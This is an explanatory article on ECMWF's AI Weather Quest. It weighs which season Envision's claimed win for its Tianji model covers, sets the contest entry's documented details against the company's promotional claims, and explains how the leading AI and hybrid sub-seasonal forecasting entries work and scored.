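For SON 2026, scores for the first five of 13 rounds were due on 18 and 25 September and 2, 9 and 16 October, so the season table covered five rounds when the Chinese article appeared on 21 October. Those rounds contained ten forecasts for each variable, five per window, but covered only six different weeks of weather, from 31 August to 11 October. ECMWF was due to have scored seven rounds by 30 October, when the international press release came out.

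### Which season Envision means

Envision announced either a lead partway through SON 2026 or the final result of JJA 2026. Arcana was in first place in either case, but only JJA 2026 was a finished season.

The timing suggests that Envision's first place was for SON 2026, not JJA 2026. According to the Chinese article, ECMWF had "recently" published the latest season's leaderboard. On 21 October the newest tables were for SON 2026, which ECMWF had been due to update on 16 October, and the leaderboard page opens on the newest season by default. The JJA 2026 results had been complete since 11 September, so Envision would have had little reason to wait almost six weeks to announce a win for that season.

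ECMWF's choice of webinar speakers also suggests this. On 24 September, it held a webinar to celebrate the Quest's first year and, according to the event page, to "present the latest seasonal rankings". *Register for the AI Weather Quest* (2026) lists the presenters as CMAandFDU, MicroEnsemble and CLINT, a team led by European institutions. After each of the three earlier seasons, the organisers had invited that season's top scorers to speak, according to ECMWF's *Awards Webinars*. Arcana was not among the presenters named for September, though it would have been an obvious choice if it had just come first overall and for every variable.

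The speaker list is weaker evidence than it looks, because ECMWF posted it on about 1 September, when it had scored 11 of the 13 JJA rounds and the order could still have changed. The webinar also covered the whole year, and ECMWF wanted leading teams from China, Europe and the United States. It could have chosen CMAandFDU as the Chinese team for its strong record over several seasons, even if Arcana was leading in JJA.

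The press release's wording somewhat supports JJA 2026. The German version is headlined *„Tianji Weather Foundation Model" von Envision gewinnt „AI Weather Quest"-Wettbewerb des ECMWF* (2026), and "gewinnt" means "wins". ECMWF names a winner only after a season ends, as it did for the winter season, when ECMWF (2026) called MicroEnsemble "the winning team of the latest period". A win announced in October 2026 would therefore have to be for JJA 2026 or an earlier season.

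But the Chinese version, 远景科技's *远景天机气象大模型登顶ECMWF人工智能气象竞赛 树立物理-AI融合预报全球新标杆* (2026), uses the verb 登顶, "to reach the top", which fits a team leading partway through just as well. The German headline may be a loose translation. The Chinese opening line also refers to the "latest edition" of the contest, which could mean either season.

The figure of "nearly 20" teams is too vague to show whether the rank comes from a complete season table or one after five rounds. A complete table would have close to 20 teams if JJA 2026 resembled the winter season. A five-round table might have a few more, because teams have had fewer chances to miss a week. ECMWF's forum has no post announcing completed results for JJA 2026, but it has none for MAM 2026 either.

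SON 2026 is the more likely season, mainly because of the timing. If so, "first" accurately described the table on 21 October, but "wins" was premature. Early leaders do not always stay in front. CLINT led the week-3 ranking when ECMWF published *MAM leaderboards are out!*, but was not among the three top scorers who presented after that season.

The leaderboards can settle the question, because they let visitors go back to earlier rounds. These settings, with the period-aggregated view, give the tables that Envision could have been describing:

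- **SON 2026 on 21 October:** round 5, which started on 10 September 2026.
- **SON 2026 on 30 October:** round 7, which started on 24 September 2026.
- **JJA 2026, final result:** round 13, which started on 6 August 2026.

Arcana's score and its model's name are in the same row as its rank. Its margin over its rivals is the difference between its best model's score and that of the best model from any other team, which will be below the second row if Arcana has two models at the top of the table. The page opens on days 19 to 25, and a lead there may not extend to days 26 to 32, so both windows are worth checking.

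For SON 2026, the latest standing is also more informative than the one in October. ECMWF was due to publish the scores for round 12 on 4 December. The season can't have an official winner until the final scores are published, which is due on Friday 11 December. ECMWF's calendar lists no webinar for SON 2026, so the leaderboard may be the main confirmation of the winner.

### What the bridge period kept and what the second year adds

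SON 2026 is a "bridge period" between the Quest's original format and an expanded one. It kept the same three variables, two windows and public rankings, so first place in SON 2026 means winning the same kind of contest that MicroEnsemble won the previous autumn, though against different competitors and in different weather.

During the bridge period, teams could also practise forecasting two new quantities: the phase of the Madden-Julian Oscillation (MJO), meaning its position on its path around the globe, and the number of tropical storm days. ECMWF checked that the files arrived and posted a list of successful submissions, but left these practice forecasts out of the public scores, so they did not affect Arcana's first place.

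Both quantities join the leaderboards in DJF 2026. For the MJO, teams give a probability for each phase and for an inactive MJO. The quintile score would not work well here because the phases do not run from low to high. ECMWF uses the Brier skill score instead:

BSS = 1 − [Σₜ Σₖ (*Y*ₜ,ₖ − *O*ₜ,ₖ)²] / [Σₜ Σₖ (*P*ₜ,ₖ − *O*ₜ,ₖ)²]

*Y* is the forecast probability of state *k*, *P* is its climatological probability, and *O* is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others. A team that puts 100% on the wrong phase gets the same penalty whether it misses by one phase or four. ECMWF checks only the Thursday of each forecast week, so a season's MJO score for one window will depend on 13 days.

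For tropical storms, teams forecast which of three ranges the number of storm days will fall into. ECMWF scores only the ocean basins active in each season: the south-western and south-eastern Indian Ocean in winter, and the Atlantic and north-western Pacific in summer and autumn.

In the second year, the overall score will still be the average of the temperature, pressure and precipitation scores, so a team can lead the overall table without forecasting the MJO or storms well.

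ECMWF is also adding regional scores to the leaderboards, which will show where a team's lead comes from. ECMWF weights the global score by area, so the tropics (30°N to 30°S) account for half of the pressure score. ECMWF's rectangle for Asia accounts for about 17% and its rectangle for Europe for only about 3%, so a team could rank first globally and still do worse than climatology in Europe.

ECMWF already publishes regional results outside the leaderboards, in spreadsheets that cover every submission and tables that cover the ten teams with the highest global scores. If Arcana led the season table, it should also appear in the top-ten tables, with separate results for each continent and window.

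The new leaderboards will label each model as data-driven, post-processing or hybrid, according to ECMWF's newsletter, which will help readers tell a model that makes its own forecast from one that corrects a dynamical model's output. ECMWF also plans to add a benchmark that averages the forecasts of several data-driven models, starting in "DJF 2027, alongside implementation of the extended framework", which probably means the winter of 2026–27. Such averages are often hard to beat because the models' errors partly cancel, so a team could rank first among the entrants and still score below the benchmark.

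## What Envision entered

ECMWF's page for Arcana lists five people and three models. The team leader, Yuchen Zhang, works for Envision Energy. Lanxiang Xing and Huakun Luo registered as students at the Tsinghua University Envision Sustainability Research Institute. Yuchen Ma registered as a student at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Mingsheng Long as a researcher there. Envision produced the contest entry jointly with a university, although it calls Tianji "independently developed".

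The team's page doesn't mention Tianji, but Envision's announcement gives Arcana as Tianji's code name in the contest. A matching name also supports the link. 中金在线's *全球首个物理AI气象大模型亮相北风展，“远景天机”提升AI风储一体机发电收益* (2026) reports a talk at a Beijing wind energy fair by 张育宸 (Zhang Yuchen), Tianji's chief scientist. So there is little doubt that Tianji's developers made the entry. It is harder to establish how much of the commercial product went into it.

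### The three models

The models are called ArcanaSpherical, ArcanaSphericalv2 and ArcanaSphericalBeta. ECMWF asks every team to fill in a questionnaire about each model, and Arcana gave short answers. All three are transformers, a type of neural network explained below, and the team trained them on daily averages from ERA5. For each model, the team reports one to five developers, 8 to 48 ordinary processors and 16 to 64 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training a neural network.

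The answers differ substantially only in the starting data. ArcanaSphericalv2 starts from ERA5 alone, while the other two also use "HRES 0h", hour 0 of ECMWF's high-resolution operational forecast. Hour 0 is ECMWF's best estimate of the atmosphere when the forecast begins.

This affects how recent the starting data can be. Operational data arrive within hours, while the near-real-time version of ERA5 runs about five days behind. When submissions close on Sunday night, ERA5 reaches roughly to the previous Tuesday, but the contest allows data up to the end of Wednesday. A model that relies on ERA5 alone therefore probably starts about a day earlier and has to forecast one more day. But HRES comes from a newer version of ECMWF's model with a finer grid, so a network trained only on ERA5 receives input that differs slightly from its training data. Comparing the three models' scores might show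 which disadvantage is larger, unless the models also differ in ways that the team didn't report. ArcanaSpherical and ArcanaSphericalBeta must, because the team gave the same answers for both.

According to the questionnaire, Zhang provided the ideas, Xing ran the main experiments, and Luo and Ma processed the data and validated the model. Yet the team answered "No" when asked whether it had validated the model against observations or independent data before entering. Both answers can be true if Luo and Ma tested the model on years of ERA5 data left out of training. The team also reported no publications or presentations about any of the three models, so the explanation below draws on published models of the same general kind.

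### How a transformer forecasts the weather

Researchers first developed transformers to process language, then adapted them to images. *Dandelion* (2026), a study of neural networks for simulating planets, describes the usual method for images. The transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information from different tokens through a calculation called attention.

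For weather, the "image" is a stack of maps of quantities such as temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at different heights. On the Quest's 1.5-degree grid, patches of 4 × 4 points would give about 1,800 tokens. To update patch *i*, the network takes a weighted average of information from all the patches *j*:

new token *i* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, where *a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ᵢₘ)

- *v*ⱼ is the information that patch *j* contributes.
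- *s*ᵢⱼ is a relevance score, which the network calculates from the contents of both patches using numbers it learned in training.
- *a*ᵢⱼ is the resulting weight. The weights for each patch add up to 1.

Suppose that only three patches could influence the weather over Ireland, with relevance scores of 2 for the Atlantic to the west, 1 for Iceland and 0 for Spain. The exponentials of these scores are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the wind turns southerly, the contents of the patches change, and the network can give Spain a higher weight. In real models, the scores are rarely this easy to interpret.

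After each round of attention, the network processes every token separately. It repeats both steps several times, then converts the tokens back into maps. Attention can pass information directly between distant patches, such as from one over the Indian Ocean to one over Europe. That could help with forecasts three or four weeks ahead, when tropical rainfall is one of the few useful signals for weather elsewhere.

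The drawback is the amount of computation, since 1,800 patches make 1,800², or about 3.2 million, pairs to compare. Halving the grid spacing while keeping 4 × 4 points per patch gives four times as many patches and 16 times as many pairs. *CaFA* (2024) reduces the computation by splitting the attention calculation into smaller parts. On a 1.5-degree grid, its accuracy up to seven days ahead was on a par with that of the best purely data-driven models of the time. Other designs compare each patch only with those in a window around it.

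### Why the model is spherical

The points on a grid of latitudes and longitudes crowd together towards the poles. On the Quest's grid, about a third of the points lie poleward of 60 degrees, in regions that cover only 13% of the Earth's surface. *HEAL-ViT* (2024) points out that a transformer that treats such a grid as an ordinary image spends a disproportionate share of its computing on the polar regions.

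The patches also change shape with latitude. A patch of 4 × 4 points is about 670 km wide and 670 km tall at the equator. At 84 degrees north it is just as tall but only 70 km wide. The network converts every patch into a token in the same way, so it has to learn separately what a storm looks like at each latitude. The flat map distorts distances too. Two places at 84 degrees north on opposite sides of the pole are about 1,300 km apart, but on the map they are separated by half its width. The map also ends at its left and right edges, although the atmosphere continues across them.

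"Spherical" could refer to any of several remedies:

- **Joining the edges.** *Searth Transformer* (2026) lets attention windows cross the map's left and right edges and blocks them at the top and bottom. The block stops the network from treating the Arctic and Antarctic as neighbours, but it doesn't connect the two sides of the Arctic, where air does flow across the pole.
- **Using rings.** *CirT* (2025), a model built for sub-seasonal forecasting, makes each patch a circle around the globe at one latitude. A circle has no edges, so the network can describe the weather along it as a sum of waves and apply attention to the waves.
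- **Changing the grid.** *HEAL-ViT* places its patches on a mesh that covers the globe evenly.
- **Changing the attention.** *Attention on the Sphere* (2025) defines attention on the sphere itself, with windows based on real distances. Each point's contribution then has to reflect the area it represents, so that crowded polar points don't count too much.

With areas *w*, the weights in the last of these designs become

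*a*ᵢⱼ = *w*ⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ *w*ₘ exp(*s*ᵢₘ)

Arcana's team wrote only that it uses "a spherical-based transformer model", which fits all four.

The direct benefit near the poles would add little to a Quest score, because the contest also weights points by area. Everything poleward of 60 degrees counts for 13% of the pressure score. A spherical design may matter more for keeping a long forecast stable. *Attention on the Sphere* notes that forecasts from earlier flat transformers deteriorated over many steps, and a forecast to day 32 may need many.

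### Daily averages and repeated steps

Arcana's use of daily averages suits the contest. A week's average temperature is the average of its seven daily averages, so the model loses nothing that the Quest scores. Averaging also blurs fast-moving weather, so a storm travelling at 50 km an hour, which covers 1,200 km in a day, appears as a long smear. This would spoil a forecast for tomorrow afternoon. But by week 3 the position of today's storms no longer helps, and a network that doesn't have to reproduce them can use more of its capacity for slower changes.

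Daily averages leave fewer examples to learn from. ERA5 contains about 750,000 hours since 1940 but only about 31,000 days, and neighbouring days are similar. There are even fewer examples of slow influences, with perhaps two dozen El Niño events in the whole record. A large network can easily memorise such a small sample instead of learning patterns that hold in future years.

The most common way to reach day 32 is to run the network repeatedly on its own output, as AIFSgaia does. According to *FuXi* (2023), which introduced an early AI system for 15-day forecasts, errors accumulate and can eventually make the network's input unlike its training data, leading to unrealistic values.

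A team could instead train a network to predict the average for week 3 directly from today's weather. This avoids the build-up of errors, but the network doesn't have to learn how the weather develops in between, and it needs separate training for each window. Arcana's daily data suggest the step-by-step method but don't prove it, because the team didn't give the length of a step.

### From a forecast to five probabilities

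A transformer of this kind normally produces one forecast, such as a temperature of 4.2°C, while the Quest requires a probability for each quintile. The Arcana team did not explain how it gets from one to the other, although the questionnaire asks about processing before and after the model runs. Teams have five usual options, which they can combine:

1. **Vary the starting state.** This gives an ensemble of the traditional kind.
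2. **Add randomness inside the model.** ECMWF's AIFSgaia does this. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FuXi-ENS*, also describe a machine learning model designed to produce ensembles.
3. **Train several networks.** Networks that start training from different random numbers end up with slightly different forecasts.
4. **Use past errors.** The team makes one forecast and spreads the probabilities around it according to how wrong similar forecasts have been.
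5. **Predict the probabilities directly.** The network learns to output five percentages instead of a temperature.

To illustrate the fourth option, suppose a model's week-3 temperatures have a correlation of 0.3 with observed temperatures, and its latest forecast is one standard deviation warmer than normal. The best estimate of the outcome is only 0.3 standard deviations above normal, with a remaining uncertainty of √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95 standard deviations. If temperatures follow a bell curve, the probabilities from the coldest to the warmest quintile are 11.6, 16.5, 20.0, 23.4 and 28.5%. A single forecast and a record of past errors can therefore produce a sensible entry without an ensemble.

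The choice can affect the score as much as the network's design does. A network trained to minimise its average error tends to blur its forecasts as the range increases. Runs of such a network from slightly different starting states may stay too close together and make the forecast overconfident, which the Quest's score penalises heavily. ECMWF acknowledges in its questionnaire for AIFSgaia that the ensemble's spread is smaller than the variability of the real weather.

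Arcana's published forecast files may help show how the team calculated its probabilities. If every probability in a file is a multiple of 0.02, for example, the team probably counted outcomes across 50 runs. Values that vary smoothly would suggest that it used a statistical method or adjusted the counts.

### How Envision describes Tianji

Envision's account of Tianji is much grander than the questionnaire's. In the October announcement on 中金在线, project leader Zheng Ying mentions petabytes of high-resolution data and a thousand-processor computing cluster, and says Tianji produces a short-range forecast in one minute and a global forecast at all ranges in ten. The article also says Envision combines standard global weather data with its own satellite information and measurements from wind farms and other renewable energy sites.

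| Envision on Tianji | The team on its contest models |
|---|---|
| Standard global weather data | Yes: ERA5, plus HRES for starting two of the models |
| Envision's satellite data | Not mentioned |
| Measurements from wind farms | Not mentioned |
| Petabytes of data | Size not given |
| A cluster of a thousand processors | 16 to 64 GPUs |
| A global forecast in ten minutes | Running time not given |
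| Physical mechanisms combined with deep learning | "Machine learning-based weather prediction" |
| Steps of 10 minutes and a grid of 5 km | Daily averages; grid not given |

The team is unlikely to have left out satellite and wind farm data by mistake, because the questionnaire asks what data was used for training and gives observations and satellite data as examples. The team answered only "ERA5 reanalysis data". Satellite observations still contributed indirectly, because ECMWF uses them to make ERA5. Wind farm measurements would have been of little use, because they describe the wind at particular sites, while the contest covers temperature, rain and pressure on a coarse grid.

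"Petabytes" may not mean private data either. The chip company NVIDIA describes ERA5 itself as a petabyte-size data set, but the part that Arcana used must be far smaller. If the team kept 80 quantities per grid point, such as wind and temperature at a dozen or so heights, all the daily averages since 1940 would take up about 10 terabytes, or a hundredth of a petabyte, on a 0.25-degree grid. On the Quest's own grid, they would take up only about 0.3 terabytes.

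The GPU figure in the questionnaire is the maximum used to develop the model or produce forecasts, so the contest models used at most about 6% of a thousand-GPU cluster. Envision may well own such a cluster and use the rest for other work.

Tianji could plausibly produce a global forecast in ten minutes, but most AI weather models are similarly fast. In 郑 (2026), *从“看天”到“算天” AI气象模型探索应用空间*, Huang Xinwo of the technology company Tencent says that AI can cut a six-hour forecast calculation to a few minutes.

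The time steps are the clearest sign that the contest entry and the product are different. A network that works only with daily averages can't produce ten-minute forecasts, so Tianji must include at least one other component, perhaps a separate short-range model or one that adds local detail. The Quest did not test that component. The contest models could be Tianji's long-range part or versions the team built specially for the Quest.

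### What "physics AI" can mean

In Chinese, Envision calls Tianji the world's first 物理AI weather model. The term translates as either "physics AI" or "physical AI", which helps explain why the company's English texts use both. Only "physics AI" implies that the model itself contains physics.

The fullest explanation of Tianji is in 新浪网's *超越谷歌、微软、英伟达、华为，“远景天机”拿下国内外气象AI多个冠军* (2026), a promotional article from September. It divides weather models into three generations: dynamical models, "black box" models that learn purely from data, and models that combine physical mechanisms with deep learning, among which it places Tianji. It names no equation and no method for combining the two.

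Developers have several ways to do it. The lightest is to add a penalty during training whenever a forecast breaks a physical law:

training error = average (forecast − ERA5)² + *λ* × (violation of the law)²

The number *λ* sets how much the law matters compared with accuracy. One such law is that the total mass of air stays almost constant. If a model's forecasts add 0.1 hPa to the average pressure each day, the error is small after one day but reaches 3.2 hPa by day 32. Over tropical oceans, where pressure varies little from week to week, that is enough to push most forecasts into the top quintile. A penalty makes such drift less likely but doesn't rule it out. The usual correction with hindcasts also removes steady drift, so the physics may add less to a contest score than one might expect.

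A developer can also build the law into the network. Members of the Arcana team have experience with this. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet*, introduced a model that forecasts heavy rain from radar images. Yuchen Zhang, Mingsheng Long and Lanxiang Xing are among its authors, all then at Tsinghua, and they are almost certainly the people on the Arcana page. The physical part of NowcastNet follows an equation of this form:

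change in rain at a place = rain carried in by the wind − rain carried out + growth or decay

The network estimates the rain's motion and growth from recent radar images, and the equation then calculates where the rain will move. A second network adds fine detail that the equation can't supply. The researchers trained everything together to reduce the final forecast's error. According to *人工智能在气象预报中的突破性进展与科学价值* (毕馨元 and 代刊, 2025), NowcastNet extended useful forecasts of severe storms from one hour to three, and Chinese forecasters use it under the name Fenglei.

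*HelmFluid* (2023), from Xing, Long and others, applies a similar idea to fluids in general. The network predicts two simpler quantities, one for how the fluid spreads out or converges and one for how it rotates, and derives the flow from them instead of predicting the fluid's speed. The researchers named the world's climate as a future application. *Transolver++* (2025), by Luo, Xing, Long and others, is a transformer for physical problems on very complex shapes. It sorts a large number of points into 32 or 64 groups with similar physical states to avoid comparing every point with every other. On six standard tests, its error was on average 13% lower than the next-best method's.

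These papers show that the team knows how to combine physics with neural networks, but not that Arcana does so. NowcastNet's method in particular would not transfer easily, because a band of rain that moves a short distance between two radar images can cross a whole country between two daily averages.

The most thorough way to combine physics and machine learning is a hybrid model, in which a dynamical core steps the equations of motion forward and a neural network handles what the equations leave out, such as cloud formation. Arcana probably doesn't work this way, since the team would likely have said so when ECMWF asked for the model's overall design. The team chose "Machine learning-based weather prediction" and mentioned no physical component anywhere else.

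"Physics" can also be little more than a label. NVIDIA calls its PhysicsNeMo software a "Physics AI" training framework, and developers use it to train weather models on data such as ERA5. *Searth Transformer* describes the round shape of the Earth as a "physical prior", meaning knowledge built into the network in advance. By that standard, Arcana's spherical design would count as physics, but so would the designs of many models that Envision places in the second generation.

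On the available evidence, Arcana is a data-driven transformer with a spherical design. The questionnaire is too brief to rule out a physical penalty in training, but Envision has given no details of one. Some researchers who favour combining physics and AI think more work remains than the phrase "third generation" implies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Guided Multimodal Transformers are the Necessary Foundation for the Next Generation*, argue that purely data-driven models often break physical laws and that existing hybrids are still improvised. Speaking about the field in general rather than Tianji, Chen Deliang, who heads Tsinghua's Department of Earth System Science, told 郑 that AI weather models remain black boxes and that developers need to combine them with research on physical mechanisms.

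Envision has not published a comparison of the same network trained with and without the physical part. Scoring both versions on past years would show what the physics contributes.

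## How the other leading entries work, and how they scored

Arcana is a data-driven model, the most common type in the Quest, but a model of another type won the first two seasons. Talib and colleagues sort the entries into three groups. Data-driven models learn from past weather and make the whole forecast themselves. Post-processing models correct a dynamical model's forecast. Hybrid models combine dynamical forecasts with past weather data in a single machine learning system. Of the 39 models that forecast every variable throughout at least one of those two seasons, 19 were data-driven, 8 were post-processing and 7 were hybrids. A few teams did not describe their models.

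### Correcting a dynamical forecast: MicroDuet

The winning model, MicroDuet, comes from MicroEnsemble, a team of ten people from Microsoft, Harvard, MIT, the University of Toronto, the Brazilian mathematics institute IMPA and the company Rhiza Research. All three of the team's models start from ECMWF's dynamical forecast. The argument for this is that the dynamical model already contains a lot of knowledge about the atmosphere and many of its mistakes recur, so a network that has to learn only those mistakes can learn from fewer examples than one that has to learn the weather itself.

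ECMWF's *MicroEnsemble*, the page with the team's questionnaire answers, describes MicroDuet as a combination of two simpler models, Huracan and StillLearning.

Huracan uses PoET, a transformer that researchers first developed for forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. Besides comparing places on the map, PoET compares the runs of an ensemble with one another. It works in three steps:

1. The team turns each of ECMWF's 100 runs into weekly averages, using 85 quantities from the forecast, and adds 37 fixed maps.
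2. PoET adjusts every run in the light of the others. It can shift them all if the model tends to be too cold in such situations, or spread them out if they agree more closely than they should.
3. The team counts how many of the adjusted runs fall in each quintile.

PoET learned these adjustments from ECMWF's hindcasts, with ERA5 as the correct answer. Each hindcast has only ten runs, but the network accepts an ensemble of any size, so the team can train it on ten runs and use it on 100.

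ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025) includes the team's test of PoET on forecasts for 2024:

| Variable and window | PoET | ECMWF, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, week 3 | 0.189 | −0.076 |
| Temperature, week 4 | 0.167 | −0.098 |
| Pressure, week 3 | 0.098 | −0.090 |
| Pressure, week 4 | 0.066 | −0.117 |
| Precipitation, week 3 | 0.040 | 0.031 |
| Precipitation, week 4 | 0.028 | 0.016 |

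The comparison overstates PoET's advantage, because nobody would use the uncorrected forecasts. In Guan and colleagues' tests on 2016 to 2024, the standard correction alone raised the scores of ECMWF's model to as much as 0.10 for temperature and 0.11 for pressure. PoET's temperature scores are well above that, though 2024 was the warmest year on record at the time, which helped any forecast that tended to predict warmth. Its pressure scores are no higher than those of the standard correction. A fair comparison would test both on the same year.

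StillLearning corrects the probabilities instead of the individual runs. Its method, Probabilistic Bias Correction (PBC), makes a separate correction for each place and date from three ingredients: the dynamical forecast, recent observations and climatology. A much simplified version shows the idea. Suppose ECMWF's model gives a town a 50% chance of a week in the warmest quintile. Past forecasts show that at this place only 40% of any departure from the usual 20% is justified, and that a very warm recent month adds 5 percentage points. The corrected chance is then

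20% + 0.4 × (50% − 20%) + 5% = 37%

The method must also select which past forecasts to learn from. A long training period provides more examples, but the older ones may come from an earlier version of ECMWF's model or a cooler climate. Forecasts from other seasons also add examples, but the model may make different mistakes in July than in January. PBC chooses the training period adaptively, using the one that would have given the smallest errors. It needs little computing power; the team reports fewer than four GPUs for StillLearning, compared with 64 to 256 for Huracan.

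MicroDuet combines the two sets of forecasts. The team doesn't give the formula on its page, but even a plain average has a useful property. If *Y* and *Z* are the cumulative probabilities of two forecasts, the RPS of their average is

RPS(average) = ½ RPS(*Y*) + ½ RPS(*Z*) − ¼ Σ (*Y*ₖ − *Z*ₖ)²

The last term is never positive, so the average forecast always scores at least as well as the mean of the two forecasts' scores, and it gains more the more they disagree. If the true odds at a place are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, an overconfident forecast of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% has a long-run RPSS of zero, and so does climatology. Their average equals the true odds and has a long-run RPSS of 0.08.

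MicroEnsemble reports that MicroDuet has twice the skill of ECMWF's dynamical forecast after the forecast's standard correction. The corrected forecast is harder to beat than the uncorrected one.

### A correction with no training: LP

Team LP is one person, Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center, whose model LPM came close to MicroDuet in the winter season with a far simpler method. According to ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar*, LPM calculates two sets of probabilities from ECMWF's dynamical forecasts and blends them.

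For one set, Lu Peng compares the forecasts with quintile boundaries from the hindcasts, which is the standard correction. The other set uses boundaries from ERA5. Before comparing the forecasts with these, Lu Peng subtracts the ECMWF model's recent error at each grid point, measured against observations over the past four weeks for temperature and the past three for pressure. If the model has been 1.5°C too warm over a region during those four weeks, LPM lowers the forecast there by 1.5°C.

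LPM makes no such adjustment for precipitation and compares the forecast rainfall directly with the ERA5 boundaries. This did clearly better than the standard correction, which fits Guan and colleagues' finding that the standard correction lowers ECMWF's precipitation score. Blending both sets of probabilities did better still.

Lu Peng told ECMWF that the precipitation method took fewer than 100 extra lines of code and runs in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer. The method has no trained network, although the Quest is an AI contest. ECMWF counts LPM as a hybrid, but it could equally be called post-processing because every forecast starts from ECMWF's runs. The two categories are loosely defined, and ECMWF assigned models to them based on the participants' own descriptions.

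### Forecasting without a dynamical model: AIFS

ECMWF's team had the best data-driven entry in the first two seasons. Its model, AIFSgaia, uses random noise to make each run different, and the training method makes those differences meaningful.

Many AI weather models learn by minimising the average squared error of a single forecast. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, such a network does best by predicting something in between, which is a weak storm over a wide area. AIFSgaia instead makes four forecasts for each training example, and ECMWF scores them together with the fair continuous ranked probability score (fair CRPS):

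fair CRPS = (1/*M*) Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *y*| − [1 / (2*M*(*M* − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|

- *M* is the number of runs, here four.
- *x*ᵢ is the value in run *i*.
- *y* is the value in ERA5.

The first term is the average miss, and the term subtracted from it is half the average distance between two runs. Lower scores are better, so spreading the runs out improves the network's score as long as the average miss grows by less than the subtracted term.

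Suppose the observed temperature is 3°C and the four runs give 1, 2, 4 and 5°C. The average miss is 1.5, and subtracting half the average distance between runs, about 1.17, gives a score of 0.33. If all four runs gave 4.5°C, the average miss would still be 1.5, but there would be no spread to subtract, so the score would be 1.5. Over many examples, the network scores best when its runs vary as much as the real weather does in the same situation.

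"Fair" means that the expected score doesn't depend on the number of runs. ECMWF can therefore train the network with four runs, which saves computing, and produce 200 for the contest. The formula has one flaw, which is that if three of the four runs match the observation exactly, the score is zero whatever the value of the fourth. ECMWF's webinar slides mention an "almost fair" version of the score, which fixes this by keeping a small part of the ordinary CRPS.

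According to ECMWF's *AIFS*, the team trained AIFSgaia on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2024, on a grid of about 1 degree. The input covers temperature, humidity, wind and the height of pressure surfaces at 13 atmospheric levels, plus surface conditions. Forecasts start from ten slightly different versions of the latest ERA5 state, so the 200 runs differ in their starting points as well as in their noise. The questionnaire gives 28 daily steps for a forecast, too few to reach the end of the contest's second window on day 32. Schloer and colleagues describe a full forecast of 32 steps, so the figure of 28 is probably left over from an earlier set-up.

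AIFSgaia never trains on its own long forecasts, which may be why they are still overconfident. A good score one day ahead doesn't guarantee a realistic spread three weeks later. A sister model, AIFShera, works in six-hour steps and closely follows the model that ECMWF uses for shorter ranges. After basic training, AIFShera was trained further on chains of 2 to 12 steps, or up to three days. Talib and colleagues rated AIFShera, not AIFSgaia, as the best data-driven model over the first two seasons. Longer steps keep errors from accumulating, but step length is evidently not the only factor that affects a model's performance.

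AIFShera also did relatively well in three cold spells in January 2026, in Europe, across Eurasia and in North America. This is some evidence for the data-driven approach, though ECMWF chose the cases after they had happened.

Data-driven models can also be run without a supercomputer. Fahamu, a team at a climate centre in Kenya, used a public version of AIFS on a rented GPU. A forecast with 50 runs took seven hours and cost about $40. But the team's scores show that much work remains after the model has run. In the weeks Fahamu reported from the first season, its week-3 temperature and pressure scores were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, but its precipitation scores were between −1.0 and −1.5, not much better than always putting 100% on the wettest quintile. Scores that low every week suggest a systematic error in the rainfall forecasts. The low precipitation scores pulled Fahamu's average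 far below zero even in weeks when its pressure forecasts did well.

### Hybrids and blends: CMAandFDU and SBUHybrid

CMAandFDU, the team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University, entered models of two types, which makes it possible to see what a dynamical forecast adds. ECMWF's *CMAandFDU* describes all three:

| Model | Type | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fengshun | Data-driven | A transformer that adds random variations inside the network and predicts the quintiles directly |
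| FengshunAdjust | Data-driven | Several versions of Fengshun, combined by another network |
| FengshunHybrid | Hybrid | The same combination, plus ECMWF's dynamical forecast |

Because Fengshun predicts quintiles directly, the team can update it without rerunning many past years to find the model's own quintile boundaries. FengshunAdjust combines networks trained in different ways. One is trained using the CRPS, and another is a diffusion model, which produces a forecast by gradually removing noise from a random starting map.

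In the first season, the team found that FengshunHybrid did better in week 3 and FengshunAdjust in week 4. Including the dynamical forecast improved the results in week 3 but made them worse in week 4.

The formula for averages shows how that can happen. A plain average of two forecasts beats the stronger one only if the difference between their RPS values is less than half of Σ (*Y*ₖ − *Z*ₖ)². If the weaker forecast is too weak, or too similar to the stronger one, the average is worse than the stronger forecast alone. FengshunHybrid uses a trained network instead of a plain average, but the team still lists the balance between the AI and dynamical forecasts as an unsolved problem.

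Part of the benefit in week 3 may come from fresher data, which a hybrid gets through the dynamical forecast. CMAandFDU received ERA5 with a delay of six days and ECMWF's dynamical forecasts with a delay of almost three. Fengshun therefore had to start from Monday's weather, three days before the official start on Thursday.

ECMWF's *SBUHybrid* lists a much smaller team, Cheng Zheng and Edmund Chang of Stony Brook University in New York, with a hybrid model called HybridPPx. They were among the top scorers in spring 2026. Looking back on the first year, ECMWF concluded that approaches that draw on several complementary systems still do better than those that rely on a single forecast.

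### The first year, season by season

ECMWF has published the most detail about the first two seasons.

| | SON 2025 | DJF 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams taking part | 35 | 37 |
| Teams with an overall score for the full season | 13 | 18 |
| Teams whose best model beat climatology in both windows | 5 | 7 |
| Week 3 | 1st MicroEnsemble, 2nd CMAandFDU | 1st MicroEnsemble, 2nd LP, 3rd AIFS |
| Week 4 | 1st MicroEnsemble, 2nd CMAandFDU | 1st MicroEnsemble, 3rd LP, 4th AIFS |

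In their newsletter article, Loegel and colleagues describe the 13 and 18 as numbers of models, but in the slides from both webinars they are numbers of teams. The slides must be right, because 39 different models qualified over the two seasons, and 13 and 18 add up to only 31.

In SON 2025, ECMWF also compared the average score of leading AI entries with the average of the dynamical models. The AI entries did better for every variable and window. Their advantage was largest in the tropics, particularly for pressure over Indonesia and the surrounding seas. But the dynamical average included systems that scored below climatology, so it was easier to beat than ECMWF's model alone.

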